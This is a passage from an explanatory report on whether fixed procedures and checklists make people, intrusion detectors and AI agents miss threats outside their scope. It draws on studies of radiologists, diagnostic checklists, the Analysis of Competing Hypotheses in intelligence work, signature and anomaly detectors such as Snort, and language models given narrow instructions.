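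Hults and colleagues are cautious about the whole field because most of the studies in their review don't fully meet their criteria for inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, the task must not require finding it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly. Several studies placed two surprises in the same scene, for example, and someone who spots one may start looking for another. A radiologist who half expects to find other diseases may miss a breast mass because of divided attention rather than inattentional blindness.

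Divided attention and inattentional blindness may need different remedies. Training or selecting people for vigilance might help with divided attention. Hults and colleagues suggest addressing inattentional blindness with a further review by someone who has different expectations or a different task.

### Whether expertise protects

There is only weak evidence that experienced people notice more of what lies outside their task, so an organisation may not be able to rely on expertise to make up for the gaps in a procedure. In the breast mass experiment, the radiologists who found the mass averaged 12.8 years of experience, and those who missed it averaged 12.1. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the rest. Kates and colleagues found that 61% of senior doctors and 43% of trainees flagged the stray sentence, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small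 group.

In some studies, experts do notice more than novices. Hults and colleagues mention a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. But they also report that 38 of 46 medical students watching a video of an operation noticed the patient's head move, compared with only 13 of 31 anaesthetists.

In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. The analysts were right 93% of the time and the novices 69%. In the last pair, one print contained either a small gorilla near the edge or a large one spread across most of the print. The two groups noticed the small gorilla about equally often. Nine of 20 novices noticed the large one, but only two of 20 analysts did, although analysts spent about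 twice as long on the prints. The difference is statistically significant only if one includes people who mentioned the gorilla in reply to follow-up questions.

The large gorilla looked like ridges thickened by finger pressure. Analysts learn to disregard this thickening because it varies from print to print, so Robson and Tangen see the misses as a result of skill. Consistent with this account, Wu and Wolfe (2019) report in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that experts in several fields learn to look at less of an image. In one study, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that portion included 75% of the nodules.

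This kind of selective search works well as long as the important things are in the usual places. Experts search this way even without a written procedure, so taking away their checklist doesn't make them look everywhere.

### What the checklist asks for

A list of diagnoses offers the doctor possible answers. Other medical checklists give features to examine or remind the doctor to think again, and their effects have been quite different.

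Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, asked 16 trainee cardiologists to interpret 12 heart tracings and then check each interpretation. For half of the tracings, the trainees had a checklist of features to examine, such as the heart's rate and rhythm. For the other half, they had only an instruction to check their work. Their initial interpretations averaged 1.5 errors per tracing. Checking with the list reduced that average by 0.27, and checking without it reduced it by 0.04.

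Trainees in this experiment searched more widely with the checklist, looking at 65% of the 12 sections of the tracing, compared with 55% without it. They also took longer, 32 seconds instead of 21, and Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time may account for the whole benefit. In one of their earlier studies, on a heart examination simulator, clinicians corrected up to 10% of their errors with a checklist, but only if they could examine the simulator again. Going through the list from memory didn't help.

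Two features of this design probably reduced the risk that the checklist would blind trainees to things outside it. The trainees interpreted the tracing freely before they saw the checklist, so it could only add to what they had already noticed. Its items also covered the main features of any tracing, whatever the diagnosis. Sibbald and colleagues think that such a checklist suits well-defined problems but would work badly when, for example, a patient sees a doctor about general tiredness and nobody can say in advance which features matter. Many threats that a procedure doesn't cover are likely to arise in problems of this second kind.

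A general reminder avoids this difficulty because it requires no prediction. In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (2017), Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning taught 48 final-year students to ask what might threaten the patient's life, what else the problem could be, whether the evidence was sufficient, and whether their mood or surroundings were affecting their judgement. Two weeks later, these students scored a median of 18.65 out of 30 on a test of clinical decisions, compared with 18.15 for a comparison group of 40. The difference was not significant (P = 0.159).

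Students with the checklist scored higher in the first half of the test, 9.15 points to 8.18, but then lost their lead. Some said they had spent too long on the early cases and had to rush the rest, so the checklist may have helped while students had time to use it. But the early lead is weak evidence, because the researchers compared the halves only after finding no overall difference, and they had assigned whole teaching groups instead of individual students.

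Kämmer's experiment also tested a general reminder, an instruction to write down alternatives. It raised accuracy by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Kämmer and colleagues cite several other studies in which general reminders did not help. In one of these, by Shimizu and others, a list of diagnoses did improve accuracy on difficult cases.

The checklists that helped most were specific, which also makes them incomplete. A list of diagnoses added 26 points when it contained the answer, and a list of features removed nearly a fifth of the errors in reading heart tracings. The results for general reminders suggest that adding a step such as "what else could this be?" may not do much to catch what a procedure misses. The step might still help an AI agent, because an agent can answer the question every time without getting tired, and most of these studies involved students who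 may not have known enough to answer it well.

*Toward Safer Diagnoses* (Yen, Epling and colleagues, 2026), a review of the causes of diagnostic error, notes that checklists and computer systems can keep doctors from settling on a diagnosis too early but can also encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a tool's output without enough scrutiny. The extra confidence of Kämmer's students who had incomplete lists may be a mild case of this bias.

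### Why surgical checklists are different evidence

The best-known medical checklist is for surgery, and people often cite it as proof that checklists work. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, studied a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

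Later results were mixed. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted the checklists, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. They found no improvement in deaths, length of stay or readmissions, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. In Scotland, however, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 systematic review. The checklist there was part of a national safety programme, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

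Researchers have argued about whether the checklist itself or a change in operating theatre culture saved lives in the original eight hospitals. Ontario could require hospitals to adopt a checklist, but it couldn't guarantee that surgical teams used it with care. An AI agent with a procedure in its prompt can likewise skip some of the steps.

Even if the results all agreed, they would be weak evidence about how teams handle threats outside a procedure. The surgical checklist mostly covers things a team already knows it should do, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Deaths could fall because teams forgot fewer of these steps, while their ability to notice an unexpected problem stayed the same or got worse. Under one item, the surgeon goes over any critical or unexpected steps before the first incision. This might bring up a danger that no other item covers,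 but overall rates of death and complications don't measure how often that happens.

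## Experiments with structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies adopted fixed procedures because their experts had misjudged threats while working mostly without them.

### Why agencies wanted more structure

Before the September 11 attacks, intelligence agencies expected analysts to know their subject and think critically about it. A few CIA veterans had developed "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods for weighing evidence, but analysts did not have to use them. A US law of 2004 made the techniques mandatory, and most training programmes for analysts began to teach them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, trace this change to two intelligence failures: the September 11 attacks, which the 9/11 Commission investigated, and the mistaken assessments behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Britain and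 other Western countries made similar reforms.

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) notes that the agencies already knew that relying on expert judgement and intuition had drawbacks. They worried above all about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Fixed steps were meant to make analysts consider explanations they might otherwise have dismissed.

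This was a reasonable hope, but agencies did little to test it. Mandel and Dhami worked with people who teach these techniques and repeatedly encountered the attitude that analysts had "nothing to lose" by using them.

### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), one of the best-known structured techniques. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he describes it as an eight-step procedure and "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

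The analyst first lists all the possible hypotheses and then the relevant evidence. She draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Next she removes any evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. She then adds up only the negative ratings in each column and treats the hypothesis with the total closest to zero as the most likely. Finally, she checks whether the result depends on a few critical pieces of evidence, reports her conclusion, and names future events that would support or undermine it.

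Suppose an analyst applies ACH to the payroll email that asked an employee to give an attacker's app access to her mailbox. She thinks of three explanations. (The ratings are invented.)

| | Genuine message | Password theft | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender passes the authentication tests | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Link leads to Microsoft's real sign-in page | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| No attachment | 0 | 0 | −1 |
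| An app asks to read and send mail | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | −5 | −5 |

The matrix wrongly ranks "genuine message" first because it has no column for consent phishing. Removing unhelpful evidence makes the error worse. A fact that no listed hypothesis can explain is the best available sign that the list is incomplete, but the analyst deletes the app's request because it fits none of the three hypotheses and so doesn't help to choose between them. "Genuine message" then scores zero, the best possible score.

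If the analyst adds a column for consent phishing and rates the four rows −1, 2, 0 and 2, the new hypothesis wins with a total of −1. The app's request now distinguishes consent phishing from the other hypotheses, so that row stays in the matrix. The result therefore depends on the first step, which Heuer included so that analysts would not overlook an explanation. But telling analysts to list every possibility doesn't tell them how. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) relays the criticism that ACH is unclear about how to select hypotheses. A column for "something else" wouldn't help much, because hardly any evidence is inconsistent with it and it would nearly always win.

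The scoring rule is also odd because it ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 loses to a hypothesis with three ratings of 0, one of 1 and one of −1, even though almost nothing supports the second hypothesis.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. They randomly chose 25 to take half a day of training in ACH and then use it. The other 25 could work however they liked and took the training afterwards.

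The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes, the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). They had to judge which tribe a randomly chosen man belonged to. They knew 12 facts about him, including that he was under 40 and did not practise a religion, and they knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

The analysts had all the numbers needed to calculate the right answer, so their answers could be compared with it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each tribe's share of the population, or base rate, by the probability of each of the 12 facts for a member of that tribe, then scales the four results to add up to 100%. If the facts are independent of one another, the man has a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

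Dhami and colleagues separately studied the same analysts' written notes to see how they reached their answers. The main results of the two papers are below.

| | ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability (percentage points) | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between ratings of each fact's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
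| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

The analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were slightly less accurate and less coherent, meaning that their probabilities broke the rules of arithmetic more badly. Neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.14 for accuracy and 0.13 for coherence). After Mandel and colleagues adjusted everyone's probabilities to add up to 100%, the gap in accuracy shrank to about one point. They conclude that ACH can do harm, but the experiment is better evidence that it didn't help.

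Both groups did badly. Ignoring all the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of about 13 points, well below either group's. An experiment in which hardly anyone can do the task is not very sensitive to differences between methods.

ACH did help analysts recognise which facts were useful, probably because it made them compare each fact with every tribe. But analysts who were better at recognising useful facts were more accurate only in the other group, not in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the crude scoring rule wasted what the analysts had learned, though they had not predicted this result and call for replication.

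### What the steps left out

The base-rate result bears most directly on whether procedures blind people. The briefing everyone read included the base rates, which were shares of the population, but no step of ACH covers how to use them. Of the analysts using ACH, 12% took them into account, compared with 52% of the others (P = 0.002). But more of the ACH group identified all 12 facts, which the steps did require. The technique seems to have drawn analysts' attention to what its steps covered and away from other information.

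The base rates also mattered, because applying Bayes' rule to the same figures without them puts the Acanda first, at 36%, and the Conda second, at 33%. An analyst who ignored the base rates could weigh all 12 facts perfectly and still pick the rarest tribe in the region. The analysts who worked freely chose the right tribe no more often than the ACH group, so noticing the base rates did not mean they used them well. Overlooking a number in a briefing is also a less serious failure than missing a threat.

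The written notes also show that analysts followed the procedure loosely. Only five of the 25 in the ACH group counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the rule requires, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. Only 15 checked how sensitive their conclusion was to a change in assumptions. Dhami and colleagues point out that organisations also alter ACH. In its handbook, for example, the British defence ministry tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

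These experiments therefore test ACH as people use it. Most of the analysts departed from the scoring rule by counting evidence that it excludes. A guided agent whose code built the matrix would apply the rule every time, which might be worse because it would ignore that evidence.

### A more realistic task

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave vaguer evidence to 227 Canadian graduates who were not analysts. In each of six cases, the participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They had a background check with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with ratings such as "fairly reliable".

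ACH made no significant difference to whether people's two probabilities added up to 100%, whether they chose the answer they had rated more probable, or how close they came to what Bayes' rule implied from their own reading of the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel also built the cases in mirror-image pairs, so that a consistent person would give matching answers. People using ACH missed a match by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051).

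This is a poor result for a technique valued partly for its consistency. One reason may be that ACH replaces one judgement with many small ones, each open to interpretation. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which two analysts agree about the evidence but reach opposite conclusions. Both think that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. Both rate the five pieces −1 each, so A totals −5. One analyst rates the other three −2 each, so B totals −6 and A is favoured. The other analyst reserves −2 for extreme cases and rates them −1 each, so B totals −3 and is favoured instead.

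Karvetski and Mandel suggest another reason, which is that carrying out the steps of any procedure takes attention away from the subject itself. If so, a technique would do the most harm to the work of the best analysts, because they have the most good thinking to lose, and might help the worst. Nobody had tested this idea when they proposed it.

### Did it reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer meant ACH to counter confirmation bias, so a fair test should measure that bias as well as accuracy. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* that the technique reduced the bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. According to Dhami and colleagues, the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants, so neither finding is secure.

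Later experiments found no benefit from the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Karvetski and Mandel report that in Whitesmith's 2019 study of an intelligence scenario, ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), people judging a criminal case preferred questions that might clear the suspect, whether or not they used ACH. There was therefore no bias for ACH to remove, and participants did not apply it properly.

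Working analysts may have less confirmation bias than the reformers feared. Dhami and colleagues could classify how 20 of the British analysts who worked without ACH had combined the evidence, and only four of those 20 had counted just the evidence in favour of each tribe. Researchers later gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets tasks in which their choices revealed how they weighed evidence. About 66% balanced evidence for and against, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Of the few who relied solely on evidence against a hypothesis, as ACH requires, only a third changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98% of those who balanced both kinds.

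### Recalibrating and averaging

Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements by correcting the analysts' answers afterwards, without changing how the analysts reasoned. They first replaced each analyst's probabilities with the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, the correction took 5 points off each. This cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging.

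Some of this improvement occurred simply because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, which reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes steadily more accurate, which it didn't do for random answers, so the analysts' judgements did contain some information.

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) had people judge probabilities before and after using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The average of a group's judgments was more accurate before its members used ACH than after, and the difference grew with group size.

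Neither recalibrating analysts' probabilities nor averaging them can reveal a missing hypothesis, and recalibration may even hide one. Suppose an analyst gives three listed explanations 20%, 10% and 10% because she suspects that the truth is something else. Recalibration adds 20 points to each so that they total 100%, which removes her doubt from the record. Averaging doesn't help if every analyst works from the same incomplete list, although analysts who drew up separate lists could pool them.

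### The case for the technique

At least one experiment has favoured analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that in 2000 Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it offered a significant advantage.

Heuer also recommended ACH for controversial issues, where analysts may want an audit trail to show what they considered and how they reached their judgement. A matrix records which hypotheses an analyst considered, so a reviewer can see that consent phishing has no column. It's a less reliable record of how she decided. Nine of the 25 British analysts using ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their matrix. In the other group, the conclusion matched the earlier working in all 16 cases that Dhami and colleagues could check.

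Another plausible argument is that a shared matrix helps a team find exactly where its members disagree, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for it. They describe only one team experiment, in which Convertino and others tested nine groups of three students. Confirmation bias persisted in every group, but all the groups used a version of ACH, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

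The strongest objection to the experiments is that the tribe task, with its perfectly accurate numbers and neat set of answers, is unlike real analysis. Mandel and colleagues agree that the task was artificial, but see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on an unclear one. That reply isn't entirely convincing, because US government guidance recommends ACH for large amounts of data, and a method for keeping track of hundreds of reports might show little benefit with only 12 facts. The graffiti experiment used more realistic evidence, but only three items per case.

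### The missing test

For uncovered threats, the largest gap in this research is that the main experiments gave people the full list of hypotheses. In the tribe task, 48 of the 50 analysts identified all four possibilities, but the briefing had named them. The experiments therefore measure how well people weigh explanations they already have. For the break-even formula, they provide some evidence about a and c, the detection rates for covered threats with and without a procedure, but almost none about b and d, the corresponding rates for uncovered threats.

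Dhami and colleagues mention only one line of work that counted the hypotheses people came up with themselves. Kretz and others had 27 junior engineers use either Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) or one of two other techniques, and those using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses. The study was small and had no control group working without a technique, so it doesn't settle whether Heuer's first step, listing the possible hypotheses, helps people think of more of them.

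A direct test would give analysts a case file and a briefing that never mentions the true explanation, have half of them use ACH, and count how many in each group think of that explanation. Another version would give analysts a ready-made matrix without the true hypothesis, much as Kämmer and colleagues left the right illness off some students' lists, and count how many add a column. ACH could plausibly do well in the first test, because its users look for alternatives before they weigh anything. The second test is closer to the situation of an agent given a finished playbook, and the ready-made matrix might discourage analysts from looking for missing hypotheses.

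## Tests of intrusion detectors on attacks they have no rule for

Researchers have tested intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network or a computer for signs of attack, on attacks that none of their rules cover. The main experiments on analysts did not include the equivalent test, in which the right answer is missing from the list.

### Signatures and anomalies

A signature detector compares traffic with patterns from known attacks and raises an alert when one matches. James Brine's *Local Suricata Rules for Web Exploit Detections* gives a typical rule, written for the detector Suricata. Website owners sometimes leave backup copies of program files on a server, and these often contain database passwords. The rule raises an alert when an outsider requests an address ending in .php, .asp, .aspx or .jsp followed by .bak, .old, .txt, .orig or .swp. It matches "wp-config.php.txt", which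 someone requested from a server in February 2026, but not "wp-config.php.save", although some text editors leave backups with that ending.

A set of signatures is about as rigid as a procedure can be. The detector applies the same rules to all the traffic it sees, can't add or skip a rule, and does nothing about traffic that matches none of them. The release notes for Snort, a widely used free detector, list rules individually and mark many as disabled. Most of the rules are named after a particular attack.

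A signature detector such as Snort also cannot be distracted by its procedure, so tests of it measure the gaps in the procedure without any effect of distraction. A radiologist counting nodules may miss a tumour that she would have seen if she had read the scan without a set task, but Snort would find nothing without its rules.

An anomaly detector models normal traffic and flags departures from it. One common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records of normal traffic and then rebuild them. It makes larger errors when rebuilding unfamiliar traffic, so the detector raises an alert when the error passes a threshold. If a payroll server that normally sends a few small files at night suddenly sends several gigabytes to an unknown address, the error should be large. The detector needs no list of attacks, but it might also flag a new backup schedule.

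### Holm's test of Snort

Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested security specialists' frequent claim that signature detectors can't catch zero-day attacks. He ran 356 severe attacks against Snort running an old rule set. Snort detected 54% of the 173 attacks that were already public when the rules came out and 17% of the 183 newer ones, or about 31. Holm then examined how easily an attacker could evade the rules that had caught the newer attacks, and how prone those rules were to false alarms. His conservative estimate of the detection rate for new attacks was 8.2%, or 15 attacks.

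A rule can catch an attack it wasn't written for, because usually only some parts of the attack are new. Some of the new attacks that Snort caught requested files or commands known to be sensitive. Others contained a long run of "no-operation" instructions, filler that helps an attacker's code run even if the program jumps to slightly the wrong place. Zero-day attacks also often carry known payloads (the code that runs once the attacker is in) from known toolkits, according to an article published by USENIX, a computing association. A rule that matches the payload can therefore catch the attack whichever flaw it exploits.

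Esler (2013), who worked for Snort's developer Sourcefire, also wrote on the Snort mailing list that his colleagues "quite often" came across a new vulnerability that an existing rule covered. They called this "prior coverage" and added a reference to the old rule. He gave no figures, so Holm's 17% is a better guide to how often existing rules detect new attacks.

In the break-even formula, a and b are the detection rates with a procedure for covered and uncovered threats, and 54% and 17% are rough values for them. They are rough because Holm divided the attacks by age rather than by whether they had a rule. Some attacks older than the rule set may have had no rule, in which case the detection rate for attacks with a rule was above 54%. The newer attacks may also have been harder to detect for other reasons.

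A later experiment avoided the second problem by testing the same attacks against Snort rule sets from before and after each attack's publication. In 20,064 such comparisons, the newer rules alone caught the attack 2,405 times and the older rules alone caught it 48 times. Being new lowered an attack's chance of detection by about 12 percentage points, much less than the 37-point gap in Holm's results.

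Holm's figures also show what detection rate another detector would need to beat Snort. Snort caught about 35% of the attacks in his test, just over half of which were new. An anomaly detector doesn't depend on having a rule for each attack, so suppose it catches old and new attacks at the same rate. It would then have to catch more than 35% of the attacks in this sample to beat Snort, or more than 50% if only 10% of the attacks were new. In either case, it would also have to raise no more false alarms than Snort.

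### False alarms in practice

Signature detectors don't set a very high standard on false alarms. When Tjhai and others (2008) used Snort to monitor a university's web server, 96% of its alerts were false. Sommestad and Franke (2015) found that more than 98% of alerts were false during a cyber security exercise, where attacks were probably more common than usual. These figures are shares of alerts, not of harmless events. As the base-rate calculation showed, a detector can flag a very small share of harmless events and still produce mostly false alerts.

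Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* (2024) explains that a rule that fits a known attack tightly misses even modest variations, while a more general rule flags legitimate traffic. Often, only the tight rules are used because of concern about false alarms. For example, the rule for backup files could match any address with extra text after ".php". It would then catch "wp-config.php.save", but also some harmless requests.

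This choice made a large difference in the later Snort experiment. Snort raised a top-priority alert for 39% of 1,143 attempted attacks with one publisher's default rules, and for 87% with all of that publisher's rules switched on. Some of the extra rules were very broad, such as one that flagged web traffic to unusual ports. Across all the rule sets tested, switching on every rule also produced about three and a half times as many alerts on recordings of harmless traffic.

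A fixed procedure can catch many more unfamiliar attacks if its checks are broad enough, but it then has the same trouble with false alarms as an open-ended search. What a detector catches seems to depend at least as much on how specific its checks are as on whether someone fixed them in advance.

### Why anomaly detection disappointed

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors with excellent scores, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued mainly that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A program that reads handwriting is trained on examples of every letter, but an anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious.

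An anomaly detector reverses the closed-world assumption by treating any traffic that doesn't fit its model of normal traffic as a possible attack. That would work if normal traffic were uniform, but Sommer and Paxson stressed that it varies greatly, even within one network and over short periods. Most unusual traffic is therefore harmless.

Mistakes also do more harm than in other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Even a correct alert may not help much, because the analyst learns that something is unusual but not what it means. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They also blamed the shortage of realistic public data, which left researchers testing detectors on old, artificial recordings.

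They thought open-ended detection needed more structure, and advised narrowing the task by choosing a particular kind of attack and working out why a detector should be able to find it. A language model may do better on the semantic gap, since it can look into an odd event and explain it, but it faces the same variety of harmless events.

### Attack types left out of training

Researchers now usually test detectors on new attacks by removing one type of attack from the training data and checking whether the detector still flags it. Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, did this in turn for nine types in a well-known recording of laboratory traffic. They tested a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Both were trained on the other eight types as well as normal traffic, so they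 were not pure anomaly detectors.

On average, the neural network caught 86% of attacks of the type missing from its training data, and the random forest caught 81%. Detection varied widely between types. Both detectors caught nearly all the worms, but the neural network caught only 20% of the "fuzzers", which bombard a program with random input to find its weaknesses, and the random forest caught only 15%. Detection of fuzzers was about 70 percentage points higher when the training data included them. The neural network caught 96% of the type called "generic", and the random forest caught 59%.

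Sarhan and colleagues found that the attacks with low detection rates tended to differ most, statistically, from the rest of the data. The relationship was weak, though, because the "generic" class differed most of all and the neural network still caught nearly all of it. Such a detector probably catches new attacks mainly when they resemble old ones, which is also how Snort's rules catch them.

The random forest wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless records in most of these tests. In Axelsson's imaginary office, with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day, that rate would produce about 400 false alarms a day.

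Detectors that learn only from normal traffic can also score well. Sarhan and colleagues cite an autoencoder by Hindy and others that scored 75% to 98% on attacks in a 2017 recording, but they warn that such detectors tend to raise so many false alarms that analysts tire of them. Zoppi and colleagues compared 17 anomaly detection methods on 11 datasets and found fuzzing, worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) the hardest attacks to detect. Worms were among the easiest in Sarhan's test, so a result for one type of attack may not hold for another method or another network.

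### How test design inflates scores

Many published scores are much too high because the test data overlap with the training data. An attack that guesses passwords, for example, produces thousands of nearly identical records. If researchers split these records at random between the training and test sets, the detector is tested on near copies of records it was trained on.

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tested detectors on the 2017 recording that Hindy and others also used. When Campos split the records randomly between training and testing, the best detectors had an F1 score of at least 0.997. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real, and 1 is perfect.) When Campos instead tested on attack campaigns that were absent from the training data, the best score fell to 0.596,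 and that detector caught only 47% of the attack records.

Mistakes in the recording caused part of the fall. On a version that other researchers had corrected, the best score on unseen campaigns was 0.949 and the detector caught 91% of the attack records. But good results on one network didn't carry over to another. Campos trained three detectors on the original 2017 recording and tested them on a closely related one from 2018, where they caught between 24% and 68% of the attack records.

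Detectors can also learn details of the laboratory instead of the attack. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined a recent collection of traffic from smart devices. With one category of attack excluded, 99.5% of the attack records came from a single machine. The researchers who made the recordings had also run each type of attack in its own period, so a detector could learn when the attacks happened. Adding the time of each record raised one detector's score from 92.6% to 99.3%, but the time would not reveal attacks this way on a real network.

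A detector can score well overall and still miss every new attack. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that caught none of the attacks from families left out of its training, yet its overall F1 stayed above 0.998. That is possible only if those attacks made up a tiny share of the test records.

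Bouke and colleagues also replayed about 703,000 records as if they were live traffic. The detector still tended to score attacks higher than harmless traffic, but it caught only 8% of the attacks because its alarm threshold no longer suited the data. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

Commercial tests can fail to measure whether a detector catches attacks it has no rule for. Cisco's paper promotes an addition to Snort that uses machine learning to catch unknown variants of known attacks. The tests it describes used mostly harmless web addresses, along with attacks that all had Snort signatures already. They show that the addition can match the existing rules, but not that it catches anything the rules miss.

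Holm's test avoids the problem of overlapping data because Snort's rules were older than the new attacks. But his attacks came from Metasploit, a public toolkit whose attacks often share payloads. An attacker who writes everything from scratch would probably be harder to catch.

### What is new about a new attack

"New" means different things in these tests. Holm's attacks were newer than the rules, and Sarhan's belonged to a type missing from the training data. A zero-day attack is new in a third sense, because it uses a flaw the defenders don't know about. An attack can be new in one of these senses without being new in the others.

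In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 937 records of zero-day vulnerabilities from the past 20 years. About 71% involved errors in how a program handles memory. In a closer study of 42 incidents from four years, they found that attackers exploited new flaws but then acted in mostly familiar ways.

One of their examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. An attacker could send a server a piece of text that, once logged, made the server fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw existed for more than eight years before it became public. Nobody had recognised this way in, although attackers had long tried to run code on other people's servers.

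A procedure could use this pattern to catch attacks that exploit unknown flaws. Nobody can write a rule for such a flaw, but a rule can check for what attackers usually do after getting in, such as starting a command shell from a web server or copying a password file. In the payroll example, the agent could check recent app permissions and mail-forwarding rules for everyone who reports a suspicious email, whatever the email looks like. This would catch the consent attack, and possibly others that nobody has thought of, without letting the agent choose its own steps.

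Jibunoh and colleagues conclude instead that defenders should put more effort into finding flaws before attackers do, partly because some zero-day attacks look statistically normal. One of their examples is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. An attacker who gets what he wants at the first step may leave nothing for later checks to find. The review could also include only discovered attacks, and undiscovered ones may well have involved less familiar behaviour.

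Detectors can also miss kinds of attack they were trained on. Roy and Minu's training data included examples of DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through what look like ordinary address lookups. Their detectors caught none of it when given only the traffic's size, timing and other behaviour, and only 28% when also given context such as ports and application details.

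Checks on later stages of an attack find the attacker only after he has got in, but for a zero-day attack that can still be long before the flaw becomes public. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* describes 18 such attacks found in data from 11 million computers. They lasted between 19 days and 30 months before the flaw became public, with a median of eight months. During that time, defenders had no rule for the flaw, so any rule that caught the attack would have had to look for something else.

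## Experiments on language models given a narrow task

Unlike Snort, a language model can recognise many things its instructions don't mention. Researchers can therefore give one model the same material with and without a narrow task and compare what it reports.

### Reporting only the nodule

In June 2026 Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of medical scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung. He gave them to several models with three instructions. One asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, one told the model to report only the nodule, and an open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.

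For each description, R_open is 1 if the model mentions the urgent problem under the open instruction and 0 if it doesn't. R_task is the same score under a narrow instruction. Shin calls the difference, R_open − R_task, the inattentional gap. A model's overall gap is the average difference over the descriptions for which R_open is 1. It corresponds to d − b in the break-even formula, which is the detection lost on uncovered threats.

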